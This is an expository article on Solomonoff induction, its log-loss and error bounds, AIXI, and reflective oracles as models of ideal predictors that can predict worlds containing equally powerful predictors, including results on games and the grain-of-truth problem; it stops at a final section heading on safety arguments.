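# Solomonoff induction and reflective oracles as idealised predictors in AI safety arguments

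## Solomonoff induction and what it guarantees

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and shifts weight towards the programs that have predicted well so far. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in the early 1960s. It needs unlimited computation, so no computer can run it exactly, but it is simple enough to prove theorems about. This makes it useful in AI safety, where several arguments concern what can still go wrong with an ideal predictor, meaning one that has unlimited computation and predicts nearly as well as any method in a very broad class. Solomonoff induction is the oldest model of such a predictor. A later model, the reflective oracle machine, can also predict worlds that contain predictors as strong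 as itself.

Solomonoff had studied at the University of Chicago, where the philosopher Rudolf Carnap taught probability, and he wanted a general theory of inductive reasoning without the shortcomings of Carnap's. According to Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he raised the problem of predicting the rest of a sequence from its start at the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. He outlined a solution in a 1960 technical report. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, then set out four models of induction, with heuristic arguments that at least three of them agree but few rigorous results. In 1978 he gave a rigorous result, the error bound derived below, by strengthening a theorem of David Willis. In his lecture *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, Solomonoff said he had refereed Willis's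 paper in 1968 and needed about six months to understand it. By 1978 the mathematician Leonid Levin had put the framework into the cleaner form used today.

### Predicting one bit at a time

The data arrive as a string of 0s and 1s. Before each bit, the predictor assigns a probability to 0 and to 1. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) treats this set-up as close to fully general because text, images and measurements all have binary codes.

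Log loss penalises a predictor by minus the logarithm, here to base 2, of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecast of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit whatever happens. A forecast of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.014 bits if it comes true and 6.6 bits if it does not. The probability that a predictor gives to a whole string is the product of its forecasts for the successive bits. Since adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, the total log loss on the string is minus the logarithm of that probability. The proofs rely mainly on this fact.

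A Bayesian predictor starts with a list of hypotheses and gives each one a weight. Its forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. After seeing each bit, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to that bit, then rescales the weights. This method is standard, and Solomonoff added a choice of hypotheses and starting weights that does not depend on the subject matter.

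### Programs as hypotheses

Take a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program (in effect, a programming language). It reads its input one bit at a time and writes its output one bit at a time, and it can never take back a bit it has written. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, describes this type, the monotone machine, in detail. Now fill the input with flips of a fair coin. Most of the resulting programs are junk, some print patterns, and a few do something intricate. Write $M(x)$ for the probability that the output begins with the string $x$. A given program of length $\ell$ turns up at the start of the input with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so

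$$M(x) = \sum_p 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the sum runs over the inputs $p$ that produce $x$, each one cut off at the point where $x$ is complete. The forecast that a 1 comes next is $M(x1)/M(x)$.

The hypotheses also include random sources, because a program can keep reading coin flips as it runs. For example, the program that copies its input to its output represents the hypothesis that the data are fair coin flips.

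The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, $K$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces or specifies it. A list of a million zeros has a small $K$, while a list of a million coin flips almost always has a $K$ of about a million, because no program much shorter than the list itself can reproduce it. Solomonoff discovered this quantity first, as a by-product of his work on induction, but it is named after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who reached it independently a few years later while studying randomness.

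The predictor can also be described as a weighted average of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a probability rule $\mu$ for generating data, with a starting weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is the rule's complexity. These weights are the universal prior. The average matches $M$ up to constant factors (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007, *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*), so it makes little difference whether one thinks of random programs or of a simplicity-weighted list.

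### A toy case

Suppose the machine has only four valid programs. One prints 0 for ever (two bits long), one copies coin flips (three bits), one repeats 01 (four bits) and one repeats 0001 (six bits). Their starting weights are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/64. The table gives the weights in sixty-fourths, before rescaling, as the bits 0, 0, 0, 1 arrive.

| | Start | After 0 | After 00 | After 000 | After 0001 |
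|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prints 0 for ever | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Copies coin flips | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Repeats 01 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats 0001 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 29 | 25 | 19 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Forecast that 0 comes next | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

After three zeros, the simplest program holds 16/18 of the weight, and the mixture gives a fourth zero a probability of 0.92. The next bit is a 1, which eliminates that program. Two hypotheses remain, and the six-bit pattern, which began with the least weight, now has two thirds of the total weight.

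The weights in the first column sum to 29/64 rather than 1 because this machine prints nothing on the inputs that carry the other 35/64. Before any data, then, the mixture assigns probability 0.39 to a zero, 0.06 to a one and 0.55 to no output. The probabilities of a zero and a one form a semimeasure, a probability assignment that may sum to less than one because some programs never produce their next output.

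The mixture gave the string 0001 a probability of 1.5/64, so its total log loss so far is 5.4 bits. The program that repeats 0001 has a log loss of zero. If the pattern continues, the coin-flip program's share of the mixture shrinks, and the mixture's total loss rises towards six bits, the length of the repeating program, without ever exceeding it.

### Dominance and the bound on log loss

The six-bit ceiling is general. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, and the term for any hypothesis $\mu$ is one of them, so for every string $x$

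$$M(x) \ge w_\mu\,\mu(x),$$

where $w_\mu$ is the starting weight of $\mu$. This property is dominance: the predictor gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that each hypothesis in its class gives it. Take minus the logarithm of both sides, put in $w_\mu = 2^{-K(\mu)}$, and the result is

$$\text{loss of } M \text{ on } x \;\le\; \text{loss of } \mu \text{ on } x \,+\, K(\mu).$$

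That is the entire proof, and Sterkenburg gives it in much the same form. It involves no averaging and no assumption about where $x$ came from. On any sequence of any length, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a given computable predictor by at most the length of that predictor's program. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* illustrates this by imagining that the mixture contains an exact copy of the reader, predicting the same bits. The copy starts with a very small weight because a person takes many bits to specify, but the mixture's total loss can exceed the reader's by at most that number of bits.

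Dominance requires more than giving every string a nonzero probability. The machine that copies its input does this, assigning $2^{-n}$ to each string of $n$ bits. But on a run of $n$ zeros it has a log loss of $n$ bits, while the all-zeroes program has none, so the gap grows without limit. Young uses this comparison to distinguish machines that can produce every string from machines whose mixture dominates.

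### From log loss to errors in probability

Log loss is a slightly abstract measure. If we now assume that the data come from some computable source $\mu$, a more natural measure is how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones.

The KL divergence from $\mu$ to $M$ is the expected extra log loss from predicting with $M$ when the data come from $\mu$. By the inequality above, it is at most $K(\mu)$ bits over the whole infinite sequence. Two further facts, both of which Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, set out, turn this into a bound on errors. The total divergence equals the sum, over all time steps, of the expected divergence between the two forecasts for the next symbol. And at each step the squared gaps between the forecasts, added up over the possible symbols, come to at most $\ln 2$ times that step's divergence in bits. With only two symbols the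 gaps are equal in size, since a forecast that is 0.1 too high for 1 is 0.1 too low for 0. The squared error for a single bit is therefore half the sum, and

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu).$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before step $t$. Treating the gaps for the two symbols as equal assumes that the forecasts sum to one, but Hutter and Muchnik state the same bound for semimeasures.

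For a source that takes 100 bits to specify, the right-hand side is about 34.7. Each error larger than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the bounded sum, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 3,470 over an infinite future. This is few for a predictor that starts with no information about the source except that it is computable. The actual number is also unlikely to be far above this bound. A result of Hutter and Muchnik, applied to the same source with forecasts scaled to sum to one, implies that the chance of more than about 8,930 such errors is below one in 20,000.

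Sources without any randomness are easier still. If $q$ is the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that came, its shortfall at that step is $1-q$. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) bounds the sum of these shortfalls over all steps by $K \ln 2$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence. When $K$ is 100, the bound is about 69. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* derives it in one line, because $1-q$ never exceeds $-\ln q$. If the predictor has to name a single bit each time, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) bounds its wrong guesses by about 1.4 times the length of any program for the sequence. Counting log loss directly gives a slightly tighter bound. A wrong guess means the predictor gave the right bit a probability of at most half, which adds at least one bit of loss, so a 100-bit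 program allows at most 100 wrong guesses. Nobody can compute the tightest such limit, because there may always be an undiscovered shorter program.

### Limits of the bound

The theorem limits how many errors occur but not when they occur, so more errors can follow a long accurate record. Consider a source that prints zeros for a billion steps and then switches to another simple pattern. Its program needs to encode the two patterns and the number one billion. Encoding a number $n$ takes at most about $2\log_2 n$ bits, which is roughly 60 here. By the billionth step the mixture is almost certain that the next symbol is zero, so it is badly wrong when the pattern changes. The theorem still holds because its bound was large enough to include these late errors from the start.

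Solomonoff's 2008 paper *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* raises the same difficulty with a more familiar example. Suppose a system answers questions about algebra until its errors are small, and the questions then switch without warning to linguistics. Nobody would expect the errors to stay small. Solomonoff's answer was that a source able to handle both subjects has a much longer description than one that handles algebra alone, so the error bound was larger than it had seemed. The theorem still holds, but a falling error rate is not a reliable sign that the learning is over.

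Solomonoff also liked to say that the errors shrink faster than $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of bits seen. Gács and Vitányi add the condition that the expected errors must decline smoothly. If the squared error were $1/k^2$ at step $2^k$ and zero at all other steps, the total would be finite, as the theorem requires, but the squared error would be about ten times $1/n$ at step 1,024 and more than two thousand times $1/n$ at around the millionth step.

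An error that is small in absolute terms can also be enormous in relative terms, which matters for predicting rare events. Hutter and Muchnik give a source for which the chance of a 1 at step $n$, after an unbroken run of zeros, is $\tfrac12 n^{-3}$. With probability about 0.45, the source never prints a 1. On that run of zeros, the universal mixture gives the next 1 a probability of about $2^{-K(n)}$, and the ratio of this forecast to the true chance grows without limit. Both probabilities go to zero, so the mismatch adds very little to the squared error.

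The guarantees about errors in probability assume a computable source. This wide class includes an example from Gács and Vitányi in which the even-numbered bits are the binary digits of π and the odd-numbered bits are random. The forecasts settle at 1/2 on the random bits and approach certainty on the digits of π. If no program can simulate the source, $K(\mu)$ is not finite and there is no bound. The log-loss guarantee still holds, but only relative to computable predictors, all of which may be doing badly.

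The error bound also depends on the choice of universal machine. Any universal machine can run another's programs if given a translator, so changing machines changes every complexity $K$ by at most the translator's length. A 50-bit translator adds at most 50 bits to any complexity and about 17 to the bound on squared error, however much data there is. This fixed constant can still be large, and Young notes that a poor enough machine makes the error bound arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg makes the related point that someone who picks two machines after seeing a particular sequence can make its complexities on them differ by any amount. In his lecture, Solomonoff embraced this dependence and treated the choice of machine as the way to include prior knowledge. He called the idea of one universal distribution for every problem a "half truth" because it would eventually work everywhere, but its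 errors would shrink very slowly for most problems. Philosophers have challenged this dependence much more forcefully.

### Why no computer can run it

No computable predictor can match Solomonoff's guarantee. For any such predictor, a program can generate a sequence by computing the probabilities the predictor gives to 0 and 1 at each step and outputting the less likely bit, or either bit if they are tied. The sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2. It incurs at least one bit of log loss at every step, so its total loss eventually exceeds any finite bound. Sterkenburg takes this argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it against Carnap in 1963. The argument implies that $M$'s forecasts are uncomputable, and that a world containing a working Solomonoff predictor generally falls outside the computable sources that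 the theorem covers.

We can still approximate $M(x)$ by running every program of up to $s$ bits for $s$ steps and adding up the weights of those whose output so far begins with $x$. As $s$ grows, the sum never falls, and it approaches $M(x)$ from below. The forecast is a ratio of two such sums, so it can move up or down as they both rise. For example, a short but very slow program may print its next bit only after a trillion steps and reverse the direction of the forecast. The forecasts are therefore limit computable, which means that a computation can approach them by repeatedly revising its answer, but it never signals that the answer is final.

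Solomonoff compared the universal distribution to the square root of 2, which no fraction equals but which people used for centuries through approximations. He added that the comparison fails in one respect, because we can never put a useful bound on the error of an approximation to the universal distribution, whereas we can for the square root of 2. He advised testing the approximation on data instead of worrying about its distance from the ideal. That is sensible for forecasting, but it gives up the theorem, which holds for the exact mixture.

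Solomonoff induction uses semimeasures because no computation can separate the programs that print forever from those that stop producing output, so the latter cannot be excluded. Sterkenburg gives a more structural account, in which no program can list exactly the computable probability measures, and a mixture that dominates all of them cannot itself be computable. Levin solved this by enlarging the class to all semimeasures that a computation can approximate from below. A program can list these, and their mixture also belongs to the class.

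The drawback is that the forecasts give some probability to there being no further output, but this loss is also bounded. Solomonoff's *Abstracts of Selected Publications* reports a 2008 result that the expected probability of no further output, summed over every step, is at most $K \ln 2$, which is again about 69 for a 100-bit source. Solomonoff still disliked the loss and preferred to rescale the forecasts so that they sum to one. Gács and Vitányi recall that he kept up a long technical argument about this with Levin and the logician Robert Solovay.

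### AIXI

Solomonoff induction only makes forecasts. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended it to an ideal agent that also acts, which he called AIXI. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The hypotheses are now programs that take the agent's actions as input and print the observations and rewards that follow, with shorter programs again getting more weight. AIXI considers every plan, where a plan specifies what to do after each possible observation. It averages each plan's future reward over all the programs that still fit the past, takes the first action of the best plan, and then plans again. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build on this combination of Bayesian sequence prediction and planning, but object that it places the agent's own decision-making outside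 the world it predicts. The error bound covers only AIXI's forecasts of what follows the actions it takes, so its forecasts about actions it never tries can stay wrong for ever.

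## Reflective oracles and predictors that belong to the world they predict

AIXI and the Solomonoff predictor it relies on both predict a world that they are not part of. This matters mainly when the world contains something as powerful as the predictor. Games contain opponents who also predict, markets contain rival forecasters, and a published forecast can change the outcome it predicts. A predictor in such a world needs hypotheses that contain predictors like itself, and the universal prior generally leaves those hypotheses out.

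### Why more computing power does not help

Putnam's construction also works against the universal mixture $M$. A world could run $M$ on the history so far and then output the bit to which $M$ assigns the lower probability, or 0 if the two are tied. $M$ would then lose at least one bit at every step. If a program of $K$ bits produced this sequence, dominance would cap the total loss at $K$ bits, but the loss is at least $K+1$ bits after $K+1$ steps. So no program produces the sequence, and the world is not among $M$'s hypotheses.

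Perfect prediction can be impossible even when the world is not hostile to the predictor. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the example of matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match while the second wins if they differ. Both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time and a copy of each other's source code. If both could predict perfectly, no pair of choices would be stable, because the loser would always have foreseen the loss and switched. If each tries to predict by running the other's code, the two programs simulate each other forever.

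A halting oracle, a hypothetical device that reports correctly whether any ordinary program eventually stops, does not remove the obstacle. A program with this device could compute $M$'s forecasts to any accuracy, but a world containing that program also contains a halting oracle, and the device only covers programs that do not use one. A stronger oracle could cover those programs, but not the programs that use the stronger oracle, and the same problem recurs with each stronger oracle. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that the obstacle remains for every deterministic oracle. By the diagonal argument, if a deterministic oracle were enough to compute the best predictor for its own class of programs, some program in that class could use the oracle to output the less likely bit at every step.

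In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) consider a weaker oracle that also fails. It reports the output of any program that halts and may answer either 0 or 1 for a program that loops. A program can ask this oracle about its own output and then output the opposite. That program always halts, so the oracle must report its output correctly, but either answer would be wrong.

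### What a reflective oracle is

A reflective oracle answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that can flip coins and consult the oracle itself. It may answer some questions at random. Each program takes a history $x$ as input and outputs the next bit, unless it runs for ever. A query consists of a program $T$, a history $x$ and a threshold $p$, a fraction between 0 and 1. The question is whether $T$, given $x$, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, and the oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no.

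Write $\lambda_T(1\mid x)$ for the probability that $T$ outputs 1 when it runs with the oracle, and $\lambda_T(0\mid x)$ for the probability that it outputs 0. The oracle is reflective if, for every program and history, there is a number $q$ with

$$\lambda_T(1\mid x) \;\le\; q \;\le\; 1-\lambda_T(0\mid x)$$

such that

- the oracle always answers 1 when $p$ is below $q$,
- it always answers 0 when $p$ is above $q$,
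- it may answer at random when $p$ equals $q$, with a fixed probability for that query and fresh randomness on each call.

If $T$ is certain to output something, the two ends of the inequality are equal, so $q$ is the probability that $T$ outputs 1. The two ends differ only if $T$ may run for ever.

The definition sets a consistency condition for oracles but doesn't say how to construct one. The oracle's answers influence what programs do, and what programs do determines which answers are correct. An oracle meets the condition if all its answers are correct given what programs do when they use it. Two very small programs illustrate this.

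### The liar and the self-fulfilling program

A standard theorem of computability theory shows that a program can contain a description of its own source code, so it can query the oracle about itself. The "liar" program queries whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer. The self-fulfilling program makes the same query and outputs the answer unchanged. In the table, $r$ is the probability that the oracle returns 1 when $q$ is exactly 1/2.

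| Value of $q$ | Oracle's answer | Chance that the liar outputs 1 | Chance that the self-fulfilling program outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1/2 | Always 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Below 1/2 | Always 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly 1/2 | 1 with probability $r$ | $1-r$ | $r$ |

Both programs always halt, so $q$ has to equal the chance that the program outputs 1. For the liar, the top two rows lead to contradictions. Only the last row works, with $q = 1/2$ and $r = 1/2$, so every reflective oracle must answer the liar's query with a fair coin flip. If the liar used a threshold of 0.9 instead, $q$ would have to be 0.9, and the oracle would answer 1 a tenth of the time.

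For the self-fulfilling program, every row is consistent, so $q$ can be 1, 0 or 1/2, and the definition doesn't favour any of these values. The oracle's other answers don't determine the value either. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that consistent answers about a set of programs that query the oracle only about one another always extend to a reflective oracle for all programs. The self-fulfilling program queries the oracle only about itself, so each of the three values occurs in some reflective oracle for all programs.

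### Why one exists

A graph can show which values of $q$ are consistent for a single program. The horizontal axis is a proposed value of $q$, and the vertical axis is the program's chance of outputting 1 if the oracle answers according to $q$. A value is consistent where the graph meets the diagonal. The liar's graph is at 1 until $q$ reaches 1/2 and then drops to 0. Randomisation at the threshold fills in the vertical line at 1/2, and the diagonal crosses that line. Without randomisation, the graph would jump past the diagonal without meeting it. The self-fulfilling program's graph jumps up at 1/2, so it meets the diagonal three times, at 0, 1/2 and 1.

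The existence proof by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano does the same for all programs at once. It uses tables with two kinds of entry. Each query has an entry giving the chance that the oracle answers 1, and each program has an entry at every stage of its computation giving a proposed $q$. Simple rules turn any table into a set of acceptable revisions. A query's new entry is 1 if the program's $q$ is above the threshold, 0 if it is below, and anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal. A program's new entry is its output if it halts at that stage with a 0 or 1. If it takes an ordinary step, the new entry is the old entry for the next stage. If it flips a coin or queries the oracle, the new entry is the weighted average of the old entries for the two possible next stages.

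A table describes a reflective oracle if it is among its own acceptable revisions. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a table exists. The theorem requires a continuity condition, and each set of acceptable revisions must be non-empty and contain every weighted average of its members. These requirements are met because the rule allows any value from 0 to 1 at the threshold. If the oracle had to answer 0 or 1 there, an average of two acceptable revisions could be unacceptable, and the liar would have no consistent entry.

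This proof does not provide a way to find the oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a search that approaches one. The search works through a list of all queries. At level $k$, it drafts answers to the first $k$ queries, rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. It then runs the relevant programs for $k$ steps and discards the draft if their behaviour contradicts it. If the draft survives, the search tries to extend it to level $k+1$, and if no extension survives, it backs up and tries another draft. Each level has finitely many possible drafts, and rounding a true reflective oracle gives an infinite chain of drafts that survive. The draft at each level therefore eventually stops changing, although the search does not indicate when this has happened. The resulting oracle is limit computable.

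### Programs that never halt

Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs for ever. Its output probabilities sum to 0.8. A reflective oracle divides the missing 0.2 between the two outcomes, in a proportion that the definition leaves open. It assigns the program some $q$ between 0.3 and 0.5, which gives a proper forecast with probability $q$ for a 1 and $1-q$ for a 0. For a program that always runs for ever, $q$ can be any value from 0 to 1.

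Any program with access to the oracle can find $q$ by binary search. It queries whether the probability exceeds 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, halving the range each time. If a threshold equals $q$, the oracle's answer is random, but $q$ stays in the range either way because it is an endpoint of both halves. The search never runs the queried program, so it cannot get stuck if that program loops forever.

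A reflective oracle doesn't solve the halting problem. An answer of 1 can mean that a program outputs 1, or that it loops and the oracle has assigned the missing probability to 1. Leike and colleagues prove that no single method can decide halting from every reflective oracle. With such a method, a program could compute the answers of a limit-computable reflective oracle outright, including the answer about itself, and then do the opposite without any randomness.

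### Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor use these pieces to rebuild Solomonoff induction. Their hypotheses are all the programs that can consult the oracle, and they first replace each program with a version that always outputs a bit. This version flips a coin. On heads, it outputs the oracle's answer at threshold 1/2. On tails, it uses that answer to move the threshold to 1/4 or 3/4, as in binary search, and flips again. The successive answers are the binary digits of $q$. The version outputs the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4 and so on, so it outputs 1 with probability exactly $q$. It needs two flips on average.

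To predict the next bit after a history $x$, the predictor draws one of these versions at random, with shorter programs more likely. It computes the probability that this version would have produced $x$ and keeps the version with that probability. If it keeps the version, it outputs that version's next bit, and otherwise it draws again. The chance that a given version is the one kept is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave to $x$, as in ordinary Bayesian updating. The procedure only flips coins, runs programs and consults the oracle, so the predictor is itself one of the programs in the class, and worlds that contain it are also in the class.

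One complication is that the method needs prior weights that sum to one. The weights $2^{-K}$ of the universal prior sum to less, and a computation can only approximate them from below. Wyeth and colleagues handle this with a program that refers to its own source code. Write $\xi$ for the forecasts of this program after the oracle has completed them, and $w_\nu$ for the weight of hypothesis $\nu$. After history $x$, the program outputs the bit $a$ with probability $\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(xa)/\xi(x)$. It gets the denominator from the oracle by asking about itself on shorter histories, so the definition is not circular. Completion never lowers a probability, and therefore

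$$\xi(xa) \;=\; \xi(x)\,\xi(a\mid x) \;\ge\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(xa) \;\ge\; w_\nu\,\nu(xa).$$

This is the same dominance property as before, except that the predictor now belongs to the class it dominates. The earlier bounds on log loss and squared error follow as before, with $K$ now measuring the length of programs that may use the oracle. The class also contains every hypothesis that a program can compute from the predictor's forecasts, and Kusum uses this to prove further guarantees about partial patterns and calibration.

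Suppose the hostile world, which outputs the bit that the predictor considers less likely, holds 0.9 of the weight, and the other hypotheses together add 0.08 to the forecast probability of a 1. If the forecast were above 1/2, the world would output 0 and the forecast would be only 0.08. If it were below 1/2, the world would output 1 and the forecast would be 0.98. The only consistent forecast is therefore 1/2, with the world outputting 1 about 47% of the time. As the world's weight approaches one, that figure approaches 50%.

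The error bound limits how long this takes. Whenever the forecast is not exactly 1/2, it differs from the world's true probability by more than 1/2, which adds more than 1/4 to the sum of squared errors. If the world's program is 100 bits long, the expected number of such steps is at most about 139. In the long run the predictor still loses one bit per step, as $M$ did, but the hostile world now behaves like a fair coin, which nothing in the class can predict any better.

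### Games between equals

Matching pennies now has a solution too. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano define an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, and payoffs between 0 and 1. A helper program outputs 1 with probability $(u_1-u_0+1)/2$, where $u_1$ and $u_0$ are the expected payoffs of the two actions. This probability exceeds 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent asks the oracle whether the helper outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. If the expected payoffs are equal, either action is optimal and the oracle may randomise.

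Let heads be action 1, and let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The first player's helper then outputs 1 with probability $b$, and the second player's with probability $1-a$. The first player therefore copies the second's more likely choice, while the second does the opposite of the first's. Together they form a liar program, and the only consistent values are $a = b = 1/2$. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. If both players win when the pennies match, each copies the other's more likely choice, and they form a self-fulfilling program instead. They can then both choose heads, both choose tails, or each choose heads with probability 1/2.

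The general theorem is that the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the agents' queries, and every equilibrium of the game arises from some reflective oracle. The agents treat one another as ordinary parts of the environment, without the explicit list of players that classical game theory needs. The paper also constructs a game from any finite set of $n$ queries about programs that call the oracle only about one another, at most $B$ times each. This game has $n(2B+1)$ players (three for the liar), and its equilibria supply consistent answers to the queries.

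### The grain of truth

Those agents already know the game and each other's programs, and having to learn them is harder. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in a repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium if their priors contain a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives positive probability to the others' actual strategies. The hard part is finding a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

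Leike and colleagues illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. They consider a class of strategies that cooperate until some fixed step, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response falls outside the class. Earlier solutions covered only toy cases like this one.

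With a reflective oracle, the class can include every environment that a program with the oracle can simulate. The Bayesian mixture over the class belongs to it, and so do the optimal strategies for that mixture, because the oracle can break ties between equally good actions. A Bayesian agent over this class therefore has a grain of truth even when its opponents are equally powerful Bayesian agents. If the oracle is limit computable, so are the optimal strategies. By contrast, *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI is not limit computable, although a version within a small margin of optimal is.

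However, accurate prediction does not guarantee good play. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing the game. One repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the rounds, while the other always plays heads and wins a third. Either could win every round by changing its pattern, but each has a prior that assigns high probability to never receiving a reward again if it deviates. Each correctly predicts what will happen if it keeps to its pattern, and so never tests its belief about what would happen if it deviated.

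The paper's remedy is Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that hypothesis for a while, then draws again. With this extra exploration, agents that start out knowing nothing about the game or one another will, after enough time, each be very likely to play a nearly best response. Which equilibrium they reach depends on their priors and on chance. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that two such agents need not learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, since permanent defection is also an equilibrium.

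Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, say that it did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. When players know the payoffs of a repeated game and see each other's moves, Bayesian players over the reflective class come close to an equilibrium without added exploration. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing nearly at random. Wyeth and colleagues also extend the limit-computable construction to more than two symbols, so it applies directly to agents with many actions and observations.

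These results seem to conflict with earlier impossibility theorems. In one, Dean Foster and Peyton Young show that if a small random amount is added to each payoff, players almost never learn to predict each other or reach equilibrium. A rational player randomises only if two actions have exactly equal value, and adding a random real number almost always breaks the tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it does not cover payoffs perturbed by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle's treatment of looping programs influences the agents' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal. The reply is sound, but it makes the result depend on exact ties, which seem hard to arrange in any physical system.

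### The reflective universal inductor

A reflective oracle still counts the missing probability of looping programs towards the mixture, so it can also push forecasts in directions unrelated to simplicity. The error bounds still hold, but Meulemans and colleagues regard this as a departure from Solomonoff's idea and propose a different oracle. Theirs answers questions about a single predictor, the reflective universal inductor $\rho$. Each question is whether $\rho(b\mid h)$ is greater than $p$, for a given history $h$, bit $b$ and threshold $p$. $\rho$ is a mixture over programs that can consult this same oracle, and programs that stop producing output drop out of the mixture. They prove that such an oracle exists and that $\rho$'s forecasts converge in every world these programs can generate.

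The construction has two drawbacks. All agents that use its oracle have the same prior, whereas a single reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors. Programs must also fix a limit on their oracle calls before computing each bit, so the agents can plan only a finite number of steps ahead.

A related result suggests that restricting the oracle to one predictor need not make it weak. Within the ordinary reflective class, Kusum constructs a dominant predictor whose forecasts alone suffice to compute every hypothesis in the class. It is unknown whether the standard reflective predictor has this property.

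Meulemans and colleagues use their oracle for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent treats its choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Two identical copies in a prisoner's dilemma can then cooperate, because each expects the other to make the same choice it does. The Nash equilibrium for that game is mutual defection, so agents that predict each other consistently may cooperate or defect, depending partly on whether they treat their own actions as evidence.

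### What remains artificial

Every party has to consult the same oracle. Suppose two players both win if their pennies match, but they use different reflective oracles. Under one oracle both players choose heads, and under the other both choose tails. Each player is certain that the pennies will match, but one plays heads and the other plays tails, so they lose. The convergence theorems don't help over repeated rounds either, because a world that runs on a different oracle may not be in the predictor's class. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for people in general. They consider it more reasonable for an agent predicting itself, and perhaps for people who share a culture or for parts of one mind.

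The theory also does not determine which consistent oracle the parties share. The oracle that Leike and colleagues' search leads to depends on the order in which the search lists the queries and tries the drafts. Meulemans and colleagues leave open whether their oracle is unique for a given prior. For some priors it probably is not. If 0.9 of the weight lay on a self-fulfilling program, for example, a first forecast of at least 0.9 and one of at most 0.1 would both appear to be consistent. Programs that never halt add more freedom because an oracle can complete them in any way. Every probability distribution over sequences, even an uncomputable one, therefore belongs to the class of some reflective oracle.

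No physical device is a reflective oracle, as Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor stress. A real predictor that reasons about another will be uncertain about the results of computations it has not finished, and a reflective oracle removes that uncertainty. The oracle also protects the predictor from the hostile world in a way that real predictors cannot count on. That world behaves like a fair coin only because it gets the forecast through the oracle, which randomises at the threshold. Someone who reads a real system's forecast off a screen can always act against it, using a fixed rule to break ties.

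The choice of oracle matters much less when forecasts have no effect on what they predict. Every computable probability distribution belongs to the reflective class whichever oracle we pick, so the error bounds hold for all computable worlds. When forecasts affect the outcome, two reflective predictors can be equally accurate and still lead to different futures, which is a safety problem if some of those futures are harmful.

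## Why safety arguments assume an ideal predictor

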